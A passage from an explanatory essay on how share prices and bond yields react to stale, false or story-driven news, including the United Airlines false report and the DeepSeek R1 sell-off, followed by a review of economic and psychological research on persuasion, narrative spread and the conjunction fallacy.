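The measured effects are also small. By linear extrapolation, a firm's share price would move an extra 1.3% if all its news changed from reprints to recombinations. American Express shares fell 7.7% the day after Citrini posted its memo. Either the memo had a far stronger effect than ordinary recombined news, or something else caused most of that fall.

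### False reports and slow corrections

EntreMed's proper price remains uncertain because old facts can still matter to a company's future. A false report followed by a prompt correction is a cleaner test, since the correction cancels the report and the price should return to where it would have been without either.

One Sunday in September 2008, a *Chicago Tribune* article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company appeared among the most-viewed business stories on a Florida newspaper's website. The article had no clear date, and Google News indexed it. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service at about 10:53.

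Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct the trading that followed. United's shares had closed at $12.30 on Friday. They began to plunge at 10:57 and hit $3.00 at 11:00, a fall of 76%. By the time Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, they had climbed back to about $8. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16 and a correction of its own at 11:29. Trading resumed at 12:30 with the shares near $11.25, and they ended the day at $10.92, down 11.2%. The old article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, which would have warned anyone who read it closely.

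Carvalho and colleagues used the S&P 500, an index of airline stocks and the price of oil to model what United's share price would have been without the mistake. Over the rest of that week United traded 19% below the estimate on average, and it didn't catch up until the seventh trading session. The model explains only about 40% of United's ordinary price movements, so chance could account for much of the gap by Thursday and Friday, but the gap in the first three sessions was too large for that.

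The economists looked for a good reason but found none. After the first day, the shares were no harder to trade than usual. One theory predicts unusual volatility when investors lose confidence in the quality of information about a company, but the shares showed none. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt the following week, but adding the health of American banks to the model barely changed the results.

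Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell that Monday. They were down 26% to 32% at their lowest points and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%, according to Liberty Street Economics (2011), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014), in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, put the total loss for airlines and United's suppliers at $4.2 billion and found that the other firms rebounded, while the effect on United lasted four days. Carvalho and colleagues found lasting effects at the four other airlines too. They attribute the disagreement to Marshall and colleagues' use of broad industry indexes instead of individual stocks.

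A lasting fall in a share price is not reliable evidence that the news behind it was sound. Every investor could know by lunchtime that the report about United was false, but the shares stayed too cheap for days.

Other hoaxes have collapsed much faster. WBHM's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* traces one from April 7, 2025, when markets were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. At about 10:11, an X account with just over 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. Stocks jumped, then fell back when the White House called the report false. The swings amounted to trillions of dollars and took place within about an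 hour.

Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. Investors had correctly expected a pause to raise stock prices sharply, and their only mistake was believing that one was under consideration that Monday.

A reporter could check the tariff story by calling the White House. But a scenario that its author has labeled as fiction contains no factual claim for an official to deny, so investors who overreact to it have to find their mistake through argument or by waiting to see what happens.

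### DeepSeek's delayed sell-off

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that reasons through problems step by step. Share prices reacted mainly between the close on Friday, January 24, and the close on Monday, January 27. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, lost 17% of its value between those two closes. The loss was about $590 billion.

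Much of what alarmed investors was at least a week old. DeepSeek had published R1's test scores along with the model, whose weights anyone could download. It charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its o1-preview model. The most striking figure, which DeepSeek had disclosed in December 2024, was the cost of training R1's base model. This was about $5.6 million, compared with estimates of $79 million to $192 million for leading American models. The figure excluded the cost of earlier research, and analysts later doubted DeepSeek's claims about its costs.

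This looks like a reaction to old news, triggered by public attention. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US rankings, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). The ranking was new information, but it had little to do with the fear that AI would need fewer chips, since a popular app needs more of them, if anything.

The delay has a reasonable explanation, though. A company's claims about its own product deserve little weight until outsiders have checked them. Independent experts spent that week testing R1 and publishing their analyses. Each favorable result made DeepSeek's claims more credible and gave new information to investors who had sensibly ignored the announcement.

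The pattern of losses also suggests that investors were considering the content of the news. Companies that supply computing power fell, while Meta gained 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%. Both buy large numbers of chips and could expect to benefit if AI became cheaper to build.

If cheap AI would have halved Nvidia's value, and investors had previously given it no chance, the 17% fall implies that they now gave it a 34% chance. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day and had recovered most of the loss by late February. Taboga adds that demand for AI chips did not decline over the following 18 months. These later events are only weak evidence that the sell-off was excessive, because a one-in-three risk usually doesn't materialize.

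Taboga compares the episode with the release of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. That time the market reacted almost immediately. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, as much as it had over DeepSeek, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%. The worst losses were at rival Chinese AI companies, with Zhipu AI down 35.1% and MiniMax down 17.1%. Kimi K3 was nearly as capable as the best models but not especially cheap to run, so it threatened its direct competitors more than it threatened chipmakers.

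So investors don't always take a week to react to a major new model, although in 2026 they had DeepSeek's example to learn from. Taboga doesn't claim that either model caused the whole decline. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip stocks generally and worrying about renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

### How markets respond to genuine AI news

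Studies of many model releases give a better idea of how markets usually treat real news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They looked at yields on US government bonds, the annual return an investor gets by buying at the current price. These bonds have no direct connection to AI, so a consistent response would suggest that investors were revising their view of the whole economy's future.

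Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a 0.1-point fall in the yield raises the price by about 1%. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outside experts had early access to the models, so information may have leaked, but the early start could also mean that something else caused the decline.

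To check whether the pattern could be a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if releases had no effect, was 0.039 with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release and a correction for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side it was 0.132, which is not significant by the usual standard. A more cautious method, which shifts the yield data forward and backward in time, gave p-values of 0.080 for the shorter window and 0.150 for the longer one.

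The evidence is stronger when the releases are grouped by how forecasts of AI progress changed. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people predict when general artificial intelligence will arrive. The typical forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group (p = 0.007 for the shorter window), and yields showed no significant change after the releases in the second. A reaction to hype alone would be less likely to match forecasters' judgments in this way, although forecasters and bond traders could be responding to the same hype.

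Andrews and Farboodi also checked the finding by dropping up to three releases at a time, controlling for economic surprises and the mood of the news, and comparing the release dates with those of Federal Reserve meetings and technology conferences. Yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, though the fall was not always statistically significant.

Even here, the right reaction is uncertain. In standard theory, people save less if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. Either belief should push yields up, but yields fell. In the simplest version of the economists' model, this means the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Yields could also fall while investors expect faster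 growth, for example if AI enriches wealthy people who save most of what they gain, or improves the US government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open models, whose weights anyone could download.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around AI model releases. Investors may have expected most of the releases, and Nvidia's price is so volatile that a small average effect would be hard to detect. Even so, the result makes the 17% fall after DeepSeek look highly unusual for a model release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), by contrast, reports that stocks more exposed to AI did better than less exposed stocks in narrow windows around 29 releases. However, that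 study dates DeepSeek's release to January 20, so a window of only a few days would miss the sell-off.

### Does news about AI's dangers affect returns?

Model releases are mostly news about what AI can do. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied news about AI's dangers, using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. Software sorted the articles into recurring themes, which Shen matched to an existing catalog of AI risks. The result was four daily measures of the newspaper's coverage, one each for privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm (which includes job losses).

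Shen then tested whether stocks that tend to rise with each kind of news earn different long-run returns. Only the misinformation measure gave a reliable result. A portfolio that bought the stocks most sensitive to it and sold the least sensitive earned about half a percent a month more than standard models predict.

But the label is misleading, because coverage in this category peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen believes that the measure tracks how clear AI policy is, and that investors demand extra return for holding stocks that do badly when policy is uncertain.

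The category closest to Citrini's story, which includes mass layoffs, showed no reliable effect, but stories about job losses could still affect share prices. Shen measured average returns over years, which would hardly change if a scare lowered a stock's price one week and the price recovered the next. The category also includes data-center investment and environmental costs, which may affect the same company in opposite directions.

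### The cases compared

The table gives the size and duration of each reaction. United Airlines and the tariff hoax are the only cases in which the warranted net move was clearly about zero.

| Case | What was new | Size of the move | Did it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntreMed, 1998 | Front-page prominence and scientists' enthusiasm; the finding was over five months old | +330% by the close | Only partly; still above 30 three weeks later, compared with 12 before |
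| Stale stories about firms (Tetlock) | Little | Smaller than for fresh news | Partly, within a week |
| Recombined stories, 2000–2014 | The combination of facts | 0.13 points more than reprints for each 10% of a firm's news | More than after reprints, within two weeks |
| United Airlines, 2008 | Nothing; an old bankruptcy mistaken for a new one | −76% at the lowest, −11.2% at the close | Yes, in about a week |
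| Tariff-pause hoax, 2025 | Nothing; the report was false | Trillions of dollars across the market | Yes, in about an hour |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Outside tests and app rankings; the model was a week old | Nvidia −17% | Mostly, within a month |
| 30 AI model releases, 2022–2025 | The models | Bond yields down by more than 0.1 points at some maturities | Not within six weeks |

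## Why a text without new facts might move a price

Stock markets often move sharply without major news. Huberman (2003), in *Behavioral finance and markets*, recounts a study that compared the major world news of 1941 to 1987 with the fifty biggest market moves. Major news accounted for only seven of the fifty and none of the top five. Smaller news may explain some of the other moves, but economists have also proposed several ways a text without new facts could move a price. Economists disagree about whether readers have learned something or made a mistake, and some of the explanations don't require anyone to believe the text.

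### Noticing facts and connecting them

Investors can't read everything, so a public fact may not affect a price until enough of them notice it. "Investor Reaction to Salient News in Closed-End Country Funds" (Klibanoff, Lamont and Wizman, 1998) examines funds that trade in New York but own shares that trade abroad. Anyone can look up what those shares are worth, yet the fund's price usually takes a few weeks to catch up with changes in their value. The price responds more strongly to those changes in weeks when news about the country is on the front page of the *New York Times*.

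If inattention is the only problem, the price moves to where it should have been and stays there. The charitable reading of EntreMed's rise is that this is what happened. The effect should also be strongest for companies that few professionals follow, but many professionals follow American Express.

An investor who notices an old fact still has to guess whether others noticed it earlier. Peress and Schmidt (2023), in *Uncertainty about What's in the Price*, model traders who use recent price moves to make that guess. If a stock has just risen, a trader with bad news about it can be fairly sure the news isn't in the price yet. If it has just fallen, others may already have sold for the same reason. Software stocks had been falling for months before the Citrini memo, so a careful reader had reason to suspect that prices already reflected the danger to software.

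Trading on stale news need not be irrational, because even careful traders sometimes guess wrong. But the dealers in this model know that some orders come from people with old information, and they set prices accordingly. Prices in the model therefore should not reverse predictably, so the reversals Tetlock found after stale stories need another explanation.

A text can also move a price by connecting facts that investors knew only separately. If the connection is sound, the share price of every company the argument covers should again move and stay at its new level, whether or not the text names the company.

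A sound argument for buying a stock on good news should also support selling it when the news turns bad. On the Monday after the front-page article about EntreMed, seven other biotechnology stocks rose by more than 25%. Huberman suggests that brokers had theories about which companies would benefit and used the publicity to pitch those theories to clients. When other laboratories failed to reproduce the research six months later, the seven stocks fell by an average of only 0.8%. If the theories had been good reasons to buy in May, the stocks should have fallen further, unless they had already lost their gains.

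### Stories that fit the past better than the truth

Readers may accept a bad argument because it explains familiar facts so well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who supply no data, only an interpretation of data that people already have. An interpretation specifies how probable those data would be in each possible state of the world. Its fit is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely the reader thought each state was beforehand:

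fit = sum over all states of (prior probability of the state × probability of the data in that state)

The reader adopts the persuader's interpretation if it fits the evidence at least as well as their own, then applies Bayes' theorem as though that interpretation were true.

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed, and starts out treating every success rate θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose that in truth the entrepreneur has had the same success rate all along. The right forecast is then 57%. The entrepreneur, however, tells the investor that everything changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. That raises the forecast to 80%, and it fits the record better:

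same rate throughout: ∫(1−θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%

new rate after the second failure: ∫(1−θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 8.3%

The false story fits five times as well as the truth, so the investor believes it.

It fits so well because the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. The turning point could have gone in four places, and the average fit across all four is only 3.8%. An investor who thought beforehand that one in ten such records contains a real turning point should now put the chance of one at about 20%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people make neither correction. They also assume that people can't come up with their own interpretations and don't take a persuader's motives into account, although the main results hold when they relax the assumption about motives.

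Noisy data make it easier to find a story that fits, and share prices are very noisy. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a popular method of reading stock charts fits Amazon's share price in January 2019 four times as well as the assumption that each day's move was a coin toss. That method gave a signal to buy, but another analyst found a different pattern in the same prices and recommended betting on a fall.

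There is a limit to how far such a story can move someone. Even the most cleverly chosen interpretation cannot raise the probability of a state above this ceiling:

highest new probability = old probability / fit of the reader's own interpretation

Readers are easier to persuade when their existing view doesn't explain the facts well. This may be why stories about AI attract readers when software stocks are falling for unclear reasons.

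Persuasion of this kind can both help and mislead the same reader. In an appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split its effect into two components. The information component is what the reader would gain by switching from their own interpretation to the true one. The framing component is the difference between holding the true interpretation and holding the persuader's. A reader who doesn't know how private credit works might understand it better after reading Citrini's memo but still end up too pessimistic.

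If two persuaders want opposite things, each must offer an interpretation that fits the entrepreneur's record better than the other's. They end up with interpretations under which the record was inevitable, so the investor learns nothing from it and returns to a forecast of 50%. The model therefore predicts that a price will overreact to an unchallenged story and recover at least partly after someone like Citadel Securities publishes a rebuttal.

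Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the model to interpretations that people hear before the data arrive, which is closer to what a scenario provides. Readers who remember Citrini's story may see the next round of software layoffs as the start of what it described. Some of the effect on prices could then come weeks later, when a company makes an ordinary announcement.

A story can also mislead by arranging accurate statistics in the wrong causal order. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) represents a narrative as a diagram of causes and effects that people fit to real correlations. In one example, a hostile country's regime is equally likely to fall whether foreign governments are hawkish or dovish. Nationalism there is strong only when policy is hawkish and the regime survives.

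Suppose each policy, dovish or hawkish, is in force half the time, and the regime falls half the time. The regime then falls in two-thirds of the cases where nationalism is weak and in none where it is strong. Someone who believes that policy affects nationalism, and that nationalism decides whether the regime falls, will combine these figures and conclude that the regime has a 67% chance of falling under a dovish policy and 33% under a hawkish one. The correlations are real, but the policy has no effect on whether the regime falls. Readers of an AI scenario in which layoffs reduce consumer spending could make a similar mistake if they rely on past correlations, because recessions cause both layoffs and lower spending.

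Eliaz and Spiegler also assume that people choose the narrative that makes them most hopeful, since a voter loses almost nothing by being wrong about public policy. This assumption fits the Citrini memo poorly, because the memo is gloomy and investors who act on a false story lose money.

### Selling without believing the story

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice, so they should pick the faces they expect others to pick. Similarly, an investor who thinks a share is worth 30 shouldn't pay 25 for it if they expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. A trader who thought Citrini's memo was nonsense could still have sold DoorDash on Monday morning because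 they expected others to sell.

Many traders may have worried privately about software companies' debts, but because the memo was so widely read, each of them knew that the others had seen the same worry. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a similar effect in betting markets, where a published probability turns scattered private opinions into common knowledge.

Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, work out the mathematics for rational traders who plan to sell soon. Suppose each trader has some private information about an asset and some public information that is equally reliable. To estimate the asset's value, the trader gives each a weight of 50%. To estimate the average trader's estimate, the trader gives the public information 75%, because everyone else has seen it too. At the next level of guessing its weight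 is 87.5%. In general:

weight on public information after k rounds = 1 − (b / (a + b))ᵏ

Here a and b are the precisions of the public and the private information. The price overweights the public information at first, then drifts slowly toward the asset's value.

This process amplifies a public signal, but it can't give weight to a signal that has none. If a memo has no evidential weight, a is zero, and so is the memo's weight in every round. For the memo to move prices this way, some traders must take it seriously, or at least other traders must suspect that some do.

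Other investors sell because they have to. Mutual funds must repay investors who withdraw, and most keep little cash. Coval and Stafford (2005), in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets*, studied American funds from 1980 to 2004. Ranked by investor flows, the funds with the heaviest withdrawals reduced or sold off 54% of their holdings in a quarter, compared with 24% for those at the other end. When many owners of the same stock had to sell at once, its price often fell far below its value and later recovered. The fall can spread to similar companies whose owners are not forced to sell. Honkanen and Schmidt (2017), in *Price and Liquidity Spillovers during Fire Sale Episodes*, found the same fall and recovery in the shares of such companies, at about a fifth of the size.

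Coval and Stafford measured withdrawals by the quarter, so their results provide little evidence about a single Monday. But they found that forced trades were predictable, and that selling ahead of forced sales and buying ahead of forced purchases earned well over 15% a year. Traders who expect a frightening story to cause withdrawals therefore have a reason to sell immediately.

### How far a story spreads

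All these mechanisms depend on how many people hear the story. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, borrows a model of epidemics to describe this. S is the number of people who haven't caught the story, I the number who are spreading it, and R the number who have stopped:

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

The contagion rate c measures how readily a story passes between people, and r is the rate at which people forget it or lose interest. In Shiller's example, one person in a group of 100 starts telling a story with c = 0.005 and r = 0.05, and almost everyone eventually picks it up. The number of tellers rises and then falls, even though both rates stay constant. The story's total reach depends on the ratio c/r, so a false story can reach as many people as a true one if it is equally catchy and memorable.

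Shiller illustrates this with the Laffer curve, a diagram showing that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue. The idea was centuries old, and the economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew the curve for White House officials at a dinner in 1974. It became famous only after 1978, when a journalist published a colorful account of Laffer drawing it on a napkin, and newspaper mentions peaked in 1981. But Ronald Reagan was campaigning for tax cuts in those years, so the story's popularity may have been as much a result of political change as a cause of it. Shiller admits that no controlled experiment has shown that narratives cause economic fluctuations.

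If selling rises and falls with the number of people telling a story, the price should slide as the story spreads and recover as people lose interest. If people still believe the story after they stop talking about it, the price could stay low. The epidemic model doesn't explain why someone who hears the story would sell. The story may change their mood. In a survey that Shiller ran with two colleagues, investors rated a stock market crash as more likely if an earthquake had occurred within 30 miles of them in the past 30 days.

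### What an 8% fall implies

Suppose a company would lose 60% of its value if AI agents displaced it, and investors put the chance of that at 5%. Its shares should trade at 97% of what they would be worth with no such danger. Investors then read a scenario, and the shares fall 8%. If nothing else has changed, the new probability follows from the price:

1 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.97

0.97 × 0.92 ≈ 0.892

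(1 − 0.892) / 0.60 ≈ 0.18

The probability has risen from 5% to about 18%. The odds went from 1:19 to roughly 1:4.6, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a persuader could cause this rise without new facts only if the known facts had a probability of about 28% or less under the investors' own interpretation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changed. If the scenario also convinced investors that displacement would wipe out the company entirely, the same fall implies a new probability of only 11% and a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

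The probability might not have changed. Investors pay less for the same prospects when they want a higher return for bearing risk, which economists call a higher risk premium. Suppose a share's dividends grow by 4% a year and its buyers require a return of 8%. Its price is next year's dividend divided by the difference between those two rates, 4%. If buyers start to require 8.35%, the price falls by 8%, even though nobody's dividend forecast has changed. A scenario could have this effect by reminding investors that the company would fail just when their other shares, and perhaps their jobs, were in danger. However, Shen found no reliable premium for the category of news that includes job losses.

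Forced selling could produce the same 8% fall. If several funds have to sell the company's shares on the same day, buyers who still think displacement is 5% likely will demand a discount for buying so many at short notice.

### What later prices can show

If the price returns to its old level without any good news, the simplest explanation is that investors gave the text too much weight and then corrected themselves. But a forced sale also produces a fall and a recovery, without anyone misjudging the evidence. A risk premium that rises for a week and then subsides has the same effect on the price. Even a recovery after a rebuttal is ambiguous, because in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model competing persuaders can reverse a change of mind whether or not it was justified.

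For example, Nechepurenko reports that the betting-market price of a contract paying $1 if Donald Trump won the election jumped by 11 cents during the June 2024 presidential debate, but was only 2 cents above its starting point four hours later. Bettors may have overreacted to Joe Biden's poor performance. The reversal could also have been a sensible response to the prospect that Biden would withdraw, since a stronger opponent would have been bad for Trump. The odds of a withdrawal rose from about 19% before the debate to roughly 50% by the next day.

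A price that stays down doesn't prove that the text was informative either. United's shares stayed underpriced for days after the correction, and unrelated bad news can also keep a price down.

Prices can also stay low for a long time after forced sales. *The Information in Fire Sales*, a study of fund managers facing withdrawals, offers a reason. The managers were more likely to sell stocks that many short sellers had already bet against, and those stocks later fell and did not recover. Some forced sales therefore reflected bad news, and outsiders who couldn't tell which ones had good reason not to buy.

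Keynes doubted that there was always a correct price to return to. He thought that where investors have no solid basis for calculation, their waves of optimism and pessimism are "unreasoning and yet in a sense legitimate". Investors in many companies exposed to AI are in that position, since most of these companies' value depends on profits a decade or more away. Researchers who want to know whether a text has changed beliefs can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking readers for their probabilities.

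## Experiments on detail and imagined outcomes

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

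The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. A geometric mean limits the effect of a few very high answers. Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, so the second estimate should have been no higher than the first. Judging the pair more probable is an example of what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

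The two estimates were inconsistent by a factor of at least 3.4. If the forecasters thought an invasion of Poland would accompany half of all breaks, their 0.47% estimate for both events together implies 0.94% for a break alone, almost seven times the other group's estimate. But the two estimates differed by only a third of a percentage point.

Students also gave the more detailed event a higher probability. Those who considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people put its probability at 2.2%, while those who considered a California earthquake that caused such a flood said 3.1%. Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the forecasters' result to predictions about technology and invites readers to count the details their favorite futurist adds.

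### Why detail can make an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people who can't calculate a probability judge something easier in its place. One substitute is availability, or how easily examples come to mind. Students expected four pages of a novel to contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Other students expected only about five with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position.

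Evidence for availability has held up in at least one large replication. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, reported that people overestimate how often certain letters begin a word, because searching memory by first letter is easier than searching by third. Ebersole and colleagues repeated the test in 2016 with about 2,900 participants and found a clear effect in the same direction.

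The other substitute is representativeness, or how well a case matches a mental picture. The best-known example is Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. When 142 students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake on a similar version.

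The details in a scenario usually supply causes, unlike Linda's feminism, which fits her description but doesn't cause her to work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of a causal detail by asking students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58% chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the error rate dropped to 29%. The extra detail was much more persuasive when it could help explain the heart attack.

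In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a suggested cause raises the estimated probability of an outcome most when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind unprompted. The forecasters in Istanbul also estimated the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, giving 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect this gap was smaller because anyone who pictures a huge fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway.

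### Did the forecasters make a mistake?

Mentioning a cause that readers would not have thought of themselves gives them useful information. Nick Tarleton, a commenter on *Burdensome Details*, bases an objection on this. If an invasion of Poland was the only reasonably likely route to a diplomatic break, and no forecaster would have thought of it unprompted, then the forecasters who read about Poland were right to give a higher probability. The others failed to imagine the invasion, and neither group made a logical error.

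Another commenter, Hastings, gives an example from arithmetic. It is very hard to tell whether a number with 180 digits has a factor beginning with 2. If someone names the factor, a computer can confirm it by division in seconds. After that check, a sensible person would be more confident in the detailed claim than they had been in the vague one.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accept that when separate groups judge the two statements, no individual can be said to have erred. They compare the design to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better even though no patient takes both. The forecasters were inconsistent as a group, but the result doesn't show which number was wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that this makes the bias hard to correct, because someone who knows about it still can't tell whether to lower the detailed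 estimate or raise the plain one.

Still, Tarleton's objection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A crisis over Poland was already a familiar possibility in July 1982, after seven months of martial law there. The effect also appears when one person sees both statements, as in the heart attack question, where everyone has the extra information.

In October 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set", even though they already knew that Borg might win.

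So the gap between the two groups' forecasts was probably part error and part sensible response to a reminder, though we don't know how much of each. A better test for this purpose would have mentioned Poland to both groups as a possible cause and then asked everyone about the break alone.

### Judging numbers of people

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued more broadly that it is wrong to call these answers errors, because statisticians disagree about whether a one-off event has a probability. He also argued that people stop giving them when they judge frequencies, such as how many women out of 100 are bank tellers.

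Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer conjunction errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. When they asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had suffered heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered heart attacks, 65% gave the narrower group the larger figure. When they asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead, only 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

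In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky argued that asking for numbers of people makes it easier to notice that one group contains the other, but only for those who see both questions. They asked Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description. Of the students who estimated both groups, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. When students saw only one of the questions, the median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for bank tellers who were also active feminists.

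Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, suspected that the word "and" caused the conjunction effect. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most guests will be one or the other. Some students might similarly have counted all the bank tellers and all the feminists. Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*). Hertwig predicted that the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the effect, and Kahneman that it would not.

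The table gives the mean estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each phrase. Different people judged each phrase, and in some experiments they also judged unrelated categories such as high school teachers. The last row is from *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a replication with 1,032 participants.

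| Experiment | Unrelated categories | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's wording removed the effect only in the experiment without unrelated categories, which surprised Kahneman. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes reason more carefully when they judge a category by itself. The replication counts against Hertwig's explanation because it also left out the unrelated categories and still found an effect of about half a standard deviation with both wordings.

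But the replication failed for another character, James, a college dropout who came from a bohemian family and had traveled to Asia to learn crafts. Participants estimated that 18 in 100 people like James were Republicans and 15 in 100 were "Republicans and artists", so the extra detail did not raise the estimate. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James resembles a typical artist less than Linda resembles a typical feminist.

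The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. People who see both the plain and detailed descriptions and estimate how many people fit each usually get the order right. When each person sees only one description, the detailed one tends to get higher estimates if the added detail fits very well. Readers of an AI scenario usually see only the detailed version, because the author doesn't print a bare statement of the outcome next to it.

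### Splitting an outcome into cases

The invasion of Poland narrowed the outcome to one route. A writer can also list several routes to an outcome without ruling any out, which psychologists call unpacking. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain its effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that each description has a level of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it:

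judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

A broad description usually brings only some of its cases to mind, so listing them tends to increase its support. Suppose "a recession" has a support of 2 and "no recession" has 8. The judged probability of a recession is then 2/10, or 20%. If "a recession caused by a banking crisis, an oil shock, AI layoffs or anything else" has a support of 3, the judged probability rises to 3/11, or about 27%, even though both descriptions cover the same events.

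Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on physicians in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). The physicians read about a woman with abdominal pain. One group judged the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", to which they gave 50% on average. The other group's list named three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but the second group gave them 69% in total.

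In another test, each physician estimated the probability of one of four prognoses for a hospital patient, ranging from death during the stay to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to come true, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

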